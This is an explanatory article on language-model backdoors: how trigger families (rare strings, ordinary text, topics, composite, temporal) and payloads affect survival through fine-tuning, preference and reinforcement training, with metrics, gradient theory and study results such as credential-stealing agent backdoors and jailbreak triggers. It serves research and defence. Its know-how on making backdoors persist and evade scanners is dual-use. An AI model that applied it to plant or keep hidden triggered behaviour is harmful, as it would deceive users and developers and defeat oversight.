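# How trigger design affects whether a language-model backdoor survives post-training and red-teaming

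## What is a backdoor trigger, and what must a backdoor survive?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is called the payload. Backdoors are a security problem because few developers control everything that goes into their models. Pretraining text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, and many companies build on weights that somebody else trained. An attacker who inserts a backdoor by either route still needs it to survive all later training and to go undetected, and the design of the trigger affects both.

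Suppose an attacker slips a few hundred documents into the training data of a model that answers English questions in English. In these documents, called poison, an odd marker such as `~~qv7~~` comes right before a passage of French. The model learns the association. It still answers in English when asked how long to boil an egg, but it answers in French if the question includes the marker. The marker is the trigger and the switch to French is the payload. Someone who doesn't know the marker could use the model for years without noticing anything.

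This is close to a real experiment. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, resumed the pretraining of an open 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison mixed in, until a trigger made it switch from English to German. A payload like this is harmless, and researchers can measure it in a pretrained model before any fine-tuning. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, points out that researchers can reliably measure many other payloads, such as writing vulnerable code, only after fine-tuning the model for the task.

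### From pretraining to release

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in web pages, code and papers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens to pretrain the Olmo 3 models, a family released with all its training data. The developers then did a "midtraining" run on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a shorter run on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

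Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations that pair a request with a good reply. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of replies to the same request, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to score replies from people's choices, and the main model is then trained to produce replies that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the main model to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning on tasks follows. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming job many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Some recipes add another stage. The *Instella-MoE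 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final stage after reinforcement learning in which the model learns from several teacher models.

The developer doesn't know the trigger exists, so this later data normally doesn't contain it, and any effect the training has on the backdoor is a side effect of teaching the model something else. An attacker who wants a rare string picks it because nobody writes it. The developer's fine-tuning set will have plenty of English questions with English answers, but none where the question contains `~~qv7~~` and the answer is in English, so nothing in the set directly contradicts the backdoor. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts. If the tasks never include the trigger, the model hardly ever produces the payload, so the payload is hardly ever penalized.

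That reasoning holds best for rare strings. If the trigger were any question about cooking, an ordinary fine-tuning set would contain cooking questions with English answers, which would contradict the backdoor. The more common a trigger is, the more likely clean data is to correct the backdoor by accident.

The pressure on a backdoor also depends on the amount of post-training, which varies enormously between experiments. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text and then made them into agents that operate a command line. The clean post-training consisted of about 135,000 SFT examples plus some 15,000 safety conversations, then 9,369 preference pairs, then 200 reinforcement-learning tasks. Pretraining their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, took roughly 1,700 GPU-hours,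 and all of its post-training took roughly 100. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model spent about 9 of its 56 days of training in post-training. A backdoor that survives 200 reinforcement-learning tasks has not yet been tested against the amount of post-training that a current production model receives.

### Five families of trigger

The French-answering model could have had quite different triggers with the same payload.

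| Family | What the trigger is | When the model would switch to French |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | A fixed string that almost never occurs in ordinary text | The request contains `~~qv7~~` |
| Ordinary text | Common words or strings that arise without the attacker placing them | The request mentions a file path with a certain company's name in it |
| Topic or style | A subject or meaning, however worded (a semantic trigger), or a manner of writing (a stylistic trigger) | The request is about beekeeping, or it reads like a legal contract |
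| Composite | Two or more conditions that must all hold | One marker is in the developer's instructions and another is in the user's message |
| Temporal | A condition about time | The request refers to a year after the model's training data ends |

The families differ in who must supply the trigger once the model is in use. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker must get it into the model's input, for instance by putting it on a web page that the model will read. If the trigger is ordinary text, the victim supplies it. Hu and colleagues tested a file path containing the word "anthropic", which would appear on the machines of one particular company without the attacker needing access to them.

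The oldest of these designs comes from image recognition. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to BadNets (2017), which added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class the attacker had chosen. Researchers later applied the idea to text classifiers, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative. The trigger was a meaningless token like "cf" or "bb", or a stock sentence, inserted into the review, and the payload was a wrong label.

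Such tokens look odd to readers, and much of the later work aimed to hide them. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) tried misspellings, invisible characters, synonyms that fit the sentence, and changes of verb tense. By 2021, some triggers had no fixed wording. The attacker instead rewrites a sentence in another style or grammatical form while keeping its meaning. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, also lists logic-based triggers.

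Once language models wrote text instead of choosing labels, a payload could be a whole passage. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives the examples of compliance with harmful requests, answers with slanted sentiment, and exploitable code. In the newest work, the payload is an action, such as a command that an agent runs on the user's machine. Triggers changed too. Composite triggers now place a key in each of several parts of a prompt, and *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) credits Price and colleagues (2024) with using future events as the trigger.

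Papers use inconsistent names for types of trigger. *Lethe* (2025) classifies topic and style attacks as "triggerless", although they plainly have a trigger. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) separates "explicit" triggers (characters and sentences) from "implicit" ones (style and syntax). *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "syntactic" for triggers that depend on particular tokens, whereas most other authors use the word for sentence structure.

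### Measuring a backdoor

Two rates describe how a backdoor behaves at any moment. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears anyway. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write them as

$$\text{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*]\big], \qquad \text{FTR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x) = a^*]\big].$$

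Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ an input, $x_\delta$ the same input with the trigger added, and $a^*$ the payload. The bold 1 equals one when the statement in its brackets is true and zero otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. A perfect French backdoor would have an ASR of 100% and an FTR of 0%. Souly and colleagues add a stricter check, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar-looking but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. A model that switched to French at the wrong trigger `~~qv8~~` would score low on this check.

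A small sample can give a measured FTR of zero even when the true rate is higher. Zhan and colleagues saw no false triggers in 100 clean inputs, which rules out only rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. Even a rate of 0.06%, the highest that Hu and colleagues measured on trigger-free prompts, would produce 600 stray payloads in a million requests, and somebody might report one.

One weakness of ASR is that it depends on how the tester inserts the trigger. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) noticed that the same backdoor may score near 0% with a single trigger word in a long text and near 100% with many copies in a short text. They instead counted how many insertions it takes to flip the model's answer.

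The number of attempts makes a bigger difference. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce the payload on one attempt and not on the next. Pass@1 is the average success rate per attempt. Pass@k counts a prompt as a success if at least one of $k$ attempts produces the payload. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

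Suppose post-training reduces the rate at which the marker triggers a French answer from 20% to 2%. Pass@1, the chance of success in a single attempt, has then fallen by nine tenths. Pass@32, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, has fallen by only about half, from 99.9% to $1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 48\%$. Hu and colleagues report Pass@32 as their main figure because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. That reasoning is fair for an agent that runs commands, but Pass@1 is the right measure for an attacker who gets a single chance.

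The formula assumes that every prompt has the same $p$, but real prompts differ. With a rare-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model of Hu and colleagues had a Pass@1 of 1.8% after post-training. If every prompt had the same $p$, Pass@32 would be about 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%. Nearly nine in ten prompts never produced the payload in 32 attempts, and the rest produced it about 17% of the time. When $p$ varies between prompts, Pass@k is always lower than the formula predicts from the average, so converting one metric into the other requires the results for each prompt.

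### Erasure and discovery

A backdoor faces two tests, and the first is erasure by later training that contains no trigger. Persistence is how much of the backdoor remains after that training. The natural way to measure it is to remeasure the ASR after each stage, as Zhan and colleagues do after SFT and after reinforcement learning.

A backdoor must also escape discovery. Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal it, because the model behaves normally on them. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model show harmful or hidden behaviour, and they find the backdoor if they happen upon the trigger or something close to it. Scanners examine the model itself. Some attempt trigger reconstruction, which means working out an unknown trigger, typically by searching for the input pattern that most reliably forces the bad output. NIST warns that such methods generally assume a fixed pattern, so semantic triggers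 pose a challenge to them.

A backdoor can survive post-training and still be discovered in red-teaming. If a model switched to French whenever a user mentioned food, that behavior might well survive post-training, but the first user to ask for a recipe would notice it.

### What can pass for an effect of the trigger

Comparing triggers is useful only if nothing else changes, but published experiments usually change several things at once, most obviously the payload. Switching language and producing gibberish are simple behaviors for a model, while Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to implant behaviors such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety guardrails. If a rare string tied to gibberish outlasts a topic tied to subtle code flaws, the difference may therefore be due to the payload rather than the trigger.

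The amount of poison is hard to compare across papers because they often report it as a percentage. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In their experiments, 250 documents were enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used in their main experiments sounds small, but it came to around half a million short documents, which is a large amount of poison. The way the poison is written also matters. With the same trigger, payload and poisoning rate, their largest model ended either above 90% or below 5% on Pass@32, depending on whether the documents stated the rule in prose or demonstrated it in sample conversations.

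The training stage at which a backdoor is planted may also affect whether it survives. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO switched off a backdoor planted during SFT. Hu and colleagues planted theirs during pretraining, and DPO left it essentially untouched. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that either the stage or the trigger caused the different outcomes. Model size may also matter, since Hu and colleagues found that the ASR remaining after post-training rose as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

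Even within one study, factors other than trigger design can affect the comparison between triggers. Hu and colleagues tested their rare string in unrelated command-line tasks, from which they had removed requests to download or install anything. They tested their file paths in setup requests, where it is more natural to download and run a script, as their payload does. Some of the gap between the two triggers may come from the requests around them. Results also vary by chance. Across three training runs that differed only in their random seed, Pass@32 for the rare string in the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so a ten-point difference between two trigger designs, with one run of each, would be very weak evidence that the design matters.

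## Why does later training erase some backdoors and leave others?

Post-training on clean data weakens some backdoors a great deal and others only slightly, even though the data doesn't contain the trigger. In the largest of the software agents that Zhan and colleagues backdoored, the payload appeared on all 100 triggered test inputs before the developer's fine-tuning and on only 7 afterwards.

### One step of clean training

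A model's behaviours share weights, so an update that improves its answers to ordinary questions also slightly changes what it does when the trigger is present. Zhan and colleagues estimate that change for a single training step.

Let the backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the payload when the trigger is present. The loss is near zero when the backdoor works reliably. The clean loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$ is the same kind of quantity for the normal replies in the developer's data. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and a training step moves every weight the opposite way. After one clean step,

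$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, G_{\text{cl}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}.$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step's size. $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss at $\theta$. Their inner product, $G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}$, is the sum of their weight-by-weight products. If it is negative, lowering the clean loss raises the backdoor loss and erodes the backdoor, whereas if it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) used the same expansion for text classifiers.

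A simplified version of the French-answering model has only two weights, $b$ and $w$. The probability of a French answer is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = b + wm$ and $m$ is 1 if the marker is present and 0 if not. The weight $b$ is the model's general tendency to answer in French, and $w$ is how much the marker adds to $z$. With $b=-2$ and $w=3$, the model answers in French 12% of the time without the marker and 73% of the time with it.

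The model now trains on an English question with an English answer and no marker. The clean gradient is 0.12 for $b$ and zero for $w$, which has no effect without the marker. The backdoor gradient is $-0.27$ for both, so the inner product is $0.12 \times (-0.27) + 0 \times (-0.27) \approx -0.032$. With a learning rate of 1, the backdoor loss rises from 0.313 to 0.345, and the chance of a French answer after the marker drops from 73% to 71%. The step leaves $w$, the only parameter linking the marker to French, unchanged. It weakens the backdoor by lowering $b$, which makes the model less likely to answer in French with or without the marker.

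If the developer is instead building a customer-service bot for France, the clean example has a French answer. The clean gradient for $b$ is then $-0.88$, the inner product is $+0.24$, and the formula predicts that the marker will produce French 93% of the time. The exact figure is 87%, because the step is too large for the approximation to be accurate.

### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues take two properties of the backdoored model from this formula. They define strength as

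$$S = -\log(\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} + \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A higher $S$ means that the model ties the payload more firmly to the trigger. They define gradient compatibility as

$$C = \frac{G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}}{\lVert G_{\text{bd}} \rVert},$$

where $\lVert G_{\text{bd}} \rVert$ is the length of the backdoor gradient. $C$ has the same sign as the inner product, so a negative value predicts erosion.

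A stronger backdoor is more likely to keep firing after the same clean training. Suppose that training lowers $b$ from $-2$ to $-4$. A backdoor with $w=3$ drops from firing 73% of the time to 27%, while one with $w=8$ drops only from 99.8% to 98%.

Attack success rate (ASR) tops out at 100%, so it doesn't measure how far a backdoor's strength exceeds what is needed to reach that score. A backdoor with a strength of 10.9 has a loss of about 0.00002, and one with a strength of 14.3 has a loss about thirty times smaller, but a tester would record an ASR of 100% for both. A high ASR at release is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor will last.

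### What happened in the software agents

The researchers planted a backdoor in open coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a short comment in code that the agent would read, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of credentials to an attacker's server. They then trained the models further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, with 3,000 supervised fine-tuning updates on 5,000 recordings of an agent solving software problems, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 other tasks. They used separate software problems to plant the backdoor, test it and fine-tune the models.

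| Model | Strength when planted | Compatibility when planted | ASR when planted | ASR after SFT | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

At every model size, compatibility was negative and SFT caused most of the backdoor's weakening. The 7B model had the strongest backdoor, with the least negative compatibility, and retained the most of it. This fits the account, but with only three models, the pattern could be due to chance.

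Zhan and colleagues got better evidence by making many variants of one backdoored model and comparing those that differed mainly in one property. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 23% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of nearly equal strength, ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. Neither property was enough alone. In a separate test, a variant with slightly positive compatibility but a strength of only 5.5 ended with an ASR of 5%.

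The sweeps used an earlier division of the data, in which some recordings appeared on both the attacker's side and the developer's side, and this overlap affects their absolute numbers. The ordinary 7B backdoor kept 40% under that division, twice as much as under the strict one. The 95% is probably too high for an attacker who has never seen the developer's data, but the gap between weak and strong variants is large enough to take seriously.

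Attackers can also deliberately make a backdoor more persistent. Zhan and colleagues altered the 7B model further before release, which raised its attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view with much smaller models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They taught models to refuse to answer when a trigger followed a film review, then fine-tuned them on clean reviews. They measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In a model with half a billion parameters, a rare-token trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70%. A trigger with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. After further training on code and mathematics, their ASRs were 10% and 99%, respectively.

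This comparison covers only two triggers, which may also have differed in strength. It also does not fit well with the one-step formula, which implies that clean training should have helped the backdoor at a positive similarity of 0.20. This may be partly because Cui and colleagues took gradients at the outputs of the model's last layer rather than over all its weights. Their theoretical bound on the backdoor loss also contains a term that grows with the square of the distance the weights move, which a small positive similarity may not offset.

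Another of their results shows the effect of a positive inner product more directly. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the high-similarity backdoor, training on code and mathematics alone cut the ASR to 67% and accuracy on film reviews to 81%. Mixing clean reviews back in, a common way to stop a model from losing an old skill, gave 88% accuracy and an ASR of 100%, so it preserved the backdoor along with the skill.

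### Why repeated data stops helping

In the two-weight model, clean training slows down as the model learns. When $b$ has fallen to $-4$, the model answers ordinary questions in English 98% of the time, and the clean gradient has shrunk from 0.12 to 0.018. Further training therefore has little side effect on the backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained the 7B model further. Another 3,100 updates on the same recordings lowered ASR only from 20% to 17%. When they then trained a model from near the end of that run on recordings it had never seen, ASR fell to 2%. The new recordings came from failed attempts at the tasks, while the old ones came from successes, so novelty may not be the only cause. Still, the number of updates alone is a poor measure of how much post-training a backdoor has survived.

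### Why SFT eroded more than reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning barely changed the ASR in the table, and one-point differences are not meaningful with 100 test inputs. There were hints of an increase elsewhere. In a 7B run that used the overlapping data and placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, ASR rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning. The choice of test inputs is unlikely to explain that rise, but it comes from a single training run, and Zhan and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

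The training settings, rather than anything inherent to reinforcement learning, may explain why it affected backdoors less than SFT did. SFT used a constant learning rate of 0.00005 for 3,000 updates. Reinforcement learning lasted 150 updates, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0000005 and then decayed. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, and by that measure SFT could move them at least 2,000 times as far. Reinforcement learning also included a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

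The order of the stages matters too. Reinforcement learning came after 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning, so it started with only the backdoor behavior that those updates had failed to remove. More fine-tuning on the same data hardly removed that behavior either.

The order of training cannot be the full explanation, because reinforcement learning has also left a newly planted backdoor intact. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a data-stealing backdoor in a customer-service agent and immediately afterward applied reinforcement learning, with three passes over 200 clean tasks. The agent's task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, so it did not penalize stealing data.

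SFT does not always cause the large fall in ASR that Zhan and colleagues measured. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, ASR stayed above 90% in customer-service agents and at 100% in web-browsing agents after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Poison made up between a quarter and a half of the data used to plant these backdoors, which probably made them very strong.

Research on forgetting in general gives some support to a real difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks with both methods and found that reinforcement learning made them lose less of their old ability for the same level of new skill. Forgetting increased with KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's. Reinforcement learning trains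 a model on its own attempts, which keeps it close to what it already does, while SFT can move it towards any text the developer supplies. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that SFT also disrupted more of the internal circuits behind old skills in a 3-billion-parameter model.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of this gap comes from how researchers tune SFT. In one comparison, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by about one percentage point but preserved nine more points of old ability. None of these three studies tested backdoors. If their results apply to backdoors, a developer who fine-tunes gently to preserve a model's abilities should expect to preserve any backdoor too.

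### Limits of a one-step account

The formula describes one small step, and real fine-tuning takes thousands. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested this kind of reasoning on facts that a model might forget. Their first-order model predicted the effects of small weight changes with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998, but five preregistered predictions about forgetting that they built on it failed. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the approximation.

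The formula also assumes that training moves the weights straight down the clean gradient, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the weights actually move in a different direction. Su and Zhang found that under Adam the effects stopped scaling in proportion after about ten steps.

For a strong backdoor the first-order term may not even be the main one. A behaviour that a model has learned almost perfectly sits near the bottom of its loss, where the gradient is close to zero. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, make this point about pretrained abilities and approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

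$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^{2}\,\kappa,$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the distance the weights move and $\kappa$ is the curvature, meaning how steeply the loss bends upwards in that direction. A backdoor with a loss of 0.00002 is in much the same position. Compatibility hides this because its definition divides by the length of the backdoor gradient, so $C$ can look substantial when the inner product itself is minute. It is safer to read $C$ as a sign of whether clean training starts out against the backdoor than as a forecast of how much will be left.

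A low ASR may also mean that training has suppressed the backdoor without removing it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact until training had run for orders of magnitude longer. Halving the learning rate doubles the time to suppression and quadruples the time to loss of the representation. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap between suppression and loss in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. If backdoors behave the same way, a model that no longer answers in French when the marker appears may still represent the link between the marker and French, and later training could bring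 the behaviour back.

### Predictions for each family of trigger

What follows are predictions from the account and not findings.

Backdoors triggered by **rare strings** should erode slowly and indirectly. Kurita and colleagues expected that fine-tuning would hardly change a model's internal representation of a rare word, because the word almost never appears in the training data. In the two-weight model, $w$ stays fixed while $b$ changes. Rarity therefore protects the trigger's link to the payload, but not against clean training that makes the payload itself less likely, so survival should depend mostly on the backdoor's initial strength. The rare-token trigger of Cui and colleagues is consistent with this. In their two larger models it started weaker, at 46% and 87%, and fell to 0% and 4%.

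**Ordinary text** should survive less well as a trigger than a rare string wherever the developer's data contains it. In the two-weight model, adding the marker to a clean English example makes the inner product $-0.39$, about twelve times as damaging to the backdoor as the same example without it. Zhan and colleagues tested an extreme case of a common trigger, with two variants that fired on 87% and 99% of clean inputs. Both fell to 0% within the first pass through the clean data. But text that is ordinary for the victim can still be missing from the developer's data, which would remove the disadvantage. This may be true of the file path that Hu and colleagues tested, which ended far ahead of their rare string.

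A backdoor triggered by a topic or style should erode faster the more often that topic or style appears in clean data and the more sharply the normal reply conflicts with the payload. A payload that slightly slants an opinion should outlast one that switches the reply to French, because it is closer to what the clean examples teach. Clean examples about gardening may also weaken a beekeeping trigger a little because the topics are related, whereas a random string has no related topics.

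Whether a composite trigger survives later training should depend on what the model has learned. The model may have learned two half-triggers that each add to the score for the backdoor behavior, so training on a clean example containing either half weakens the backdoor. If it has instead learned a connection that is active only when both parts are present, the same example doesn't change that connection. A combination of two common phrases could then last about as long as a rare string.

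**Temporal triggers** should last as long as the developer's training data refers only to times that don't activate them. If a backdoor fires when a prompt states a future year, clean examples that mention that year can correct it directly. If it fires on signs of events after the training cutoff, the training data will probably contain no counterexamples until somebody adds newer text.

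## How well do rare-string triggers survive post-training?

The two-weight model predicts that a rare-string backdoor should erode slowly, because training on clean data never changes the link between the string and the payload. Published results for fixed strings seem to conflict. Some backdoors still fired on nearly every prompt after two stages of post-training, while others mostly stopped working after a hundred clean examples. Much of the conflict is explained by what the payload was and whether the clean data taught the opposite behavior.

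### Gibberish survived and jailbreaks did not

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. The poisoned text imitated chats in which the user's message contained a trigger string. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using SFT on helpful conversations and on safe replies to harmful requests, followed by DPO on the same sources.

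They tried three payloads, each in its own set of models. The first was gibberish, which a website owner might use to stop chatbots from quoting a page. The second was repeating the prompt word for word, including any confidential instructions in it. The third was a jailbreak, in which the model complies with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Each set used the same models, share of poison and post-training, which makes this an unusually clean comparison of payloads.

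The gibberish backdoor survived SFT and DPO almost perfectly. Afterward, the trigger produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as gibberish if a separate language model gave its average token a probability below about 1%.

The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived. The researchers compared it with a handwritten request meant to make a clean model reveal its prompt. The backdoor did slightly worse than the request in the smallest model but leaked more of the prompt in models with more than a billion parameters.

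The jailbreak failed. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones. But their replies to triggered requests often broke down into incoherent text, so post-training had not completely removed the backdoor's effects.

Safety training may not be the reason the jailbreak backdoor failed. Zhang and colleagues could not score most of their backdoors before post-training, because a base model doesn't yet hold conversations, so the jailbreak's initial strength is unknown. In the few sample outputs they print from the 7-billion-parameter base models, the model backdoored to repeat its prompt copied a 50-token prompt exactly, while the jailbroken model rambled. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which saw only about 5% of the data in a full training run, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer.

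### How much poison a lasting backdoor needs

Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish experiment at lower poisoning rates. The backdoor worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and after post-training it was still clearly present at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. Every model saw 100 billion tokens, so the lowest rate that worked amounted to a million tokens of poison, and the rate that failed to 100,000.

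That design can't separate the effect of the poison's share of the training data from the effect of its amount, because all the models trained on datasets of the same size. Souly and colleagues used the same gibberish payload but gave larger models more data. They found that 250 poison documents were enough to install the backdoor at every model size, but 100 were too few. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the threshold lay between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. This falls inside the range from the earlier study, although the poison documents in the two studies looked quite different.

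Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, but they never post-trained those models, and they list persistence through realistic post-training as an open problem. A backdoor planted with that many documents may well survive if its payload is gibberish, given what a million tokens did in the earlier experiment, but it probably won't if the payload is harder. With 2,500 documents, Hu and colleagues' rare string produced its malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts after post-training, even with 32 attempts at each prompt.

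### Clean pretraining wears a backdoor down slowly

Souly and colleagues did test persistence with their other payload, the switch from English to German. They used a trigger of three Latin-sounding words and the open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose pretraining they had resumed. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or roughly 3.6 billion tokens.

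The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the training batches. Neither the starting ASR nor the early rate of decline reliably predicted how long a backdoor would last. All three versions started near 100%, and one fell faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three versions, the researchers don't generalize about which kind of mixing makes a backdoor last.

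A separate run included five fully poisoned batches just before the end of the model's original training schedule, followed by 995 clean steps to complete it. The attack success rate (ASR) declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. For example, if ASR fell five points between 100 and 200 steps, it would fall about five more by step 400 and another five by step 800.

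Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on strings that merely resembled the trigger. During clean pretraining it quickly stopped doing this, while its response to the real trigger faded slowly. If an attacker poisons early in pretraining, a tester scanning for rare strings is therefore less likely to set off the backdoor with a similar string.

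### Examples that contradict the payload work much faster

Safety training targets particular bad behaviours as well as adding clean text. Souly and colleagues imitated this in an appendix by treating German answers as the harmful behaviour. Their "safety data" paired German questions with English answers, the equivalent of harmful requests with harmless replies, so it targeted the payload rather than the trigger.

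They first applied this data to two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The fine-tuning data contained 90 triggered examples among 10,000 for one version and 180 for the other. Between 50 and 100 safety examples sharply reduced ASR in both versions. With at least 100, ASR was below 30%, but it did not reach zero even with 1,000.

Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 2,000 such examples brought ASR almost to zero in 250 steps, whether or not the model had first been instruction-tuned on 52,000 general examples. In the five-batch run, the same kind of backdoor in the same model had survived training on about 2 billion tokens of clean text.

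The two-weight model shows why. Give the French-answering model a third weight, $u=5$, which counts only when the question itself is in French. Without the marker, the model now answers French questions in French 95% of the time. For any clean example with an English answer, the gradient for $b$ equals the probability that the model would have answered in French. That probability is 0.12 for an English question and 0.95 for a French one. The inner product with the backdoor gradient is therefore

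$$0.95 \times (-0.27) \approx -0.26$$

for the French question, compared with −0.032 for the English one. Each contradictory example does about eight times as much damage to the backdoor, although neither contains the marker.

The same reasoning explains why gibberish payloads last. A model almost never answers an ordinary question with random characters, so clean training has very little to correct. By contrast, Souly and colleagues point out that a model that has only been through pretraining will normally continue a harmful prompt with harmful text. Refusal training has to change that behaviour a great deal, which also lowers the chance of a harmful answer when the trigger is present. In terms of gradient compatibility, refusals and a jailbreak payload are highly incompatible.

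### Clean preference training against a jailbreak

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* gives a clearer before-and-after measurement for jailbreaks. The experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The SFT data had 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. To plant the backdoor, the researchers added a trigger to some harmful requests and replaced their refusals with compliant answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an ASR above 90%, and the models gave almost no harmful answers without the trigger.

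The trigger was an ordinary English sentence asking for an honest answer, so it was not strictly a rare string. But that exact sentence is unlikely to appear in preference data, and in that respect it should behave much like one. Clean data could still contain similar requests for honesty, which might weaken the backdoor a little.

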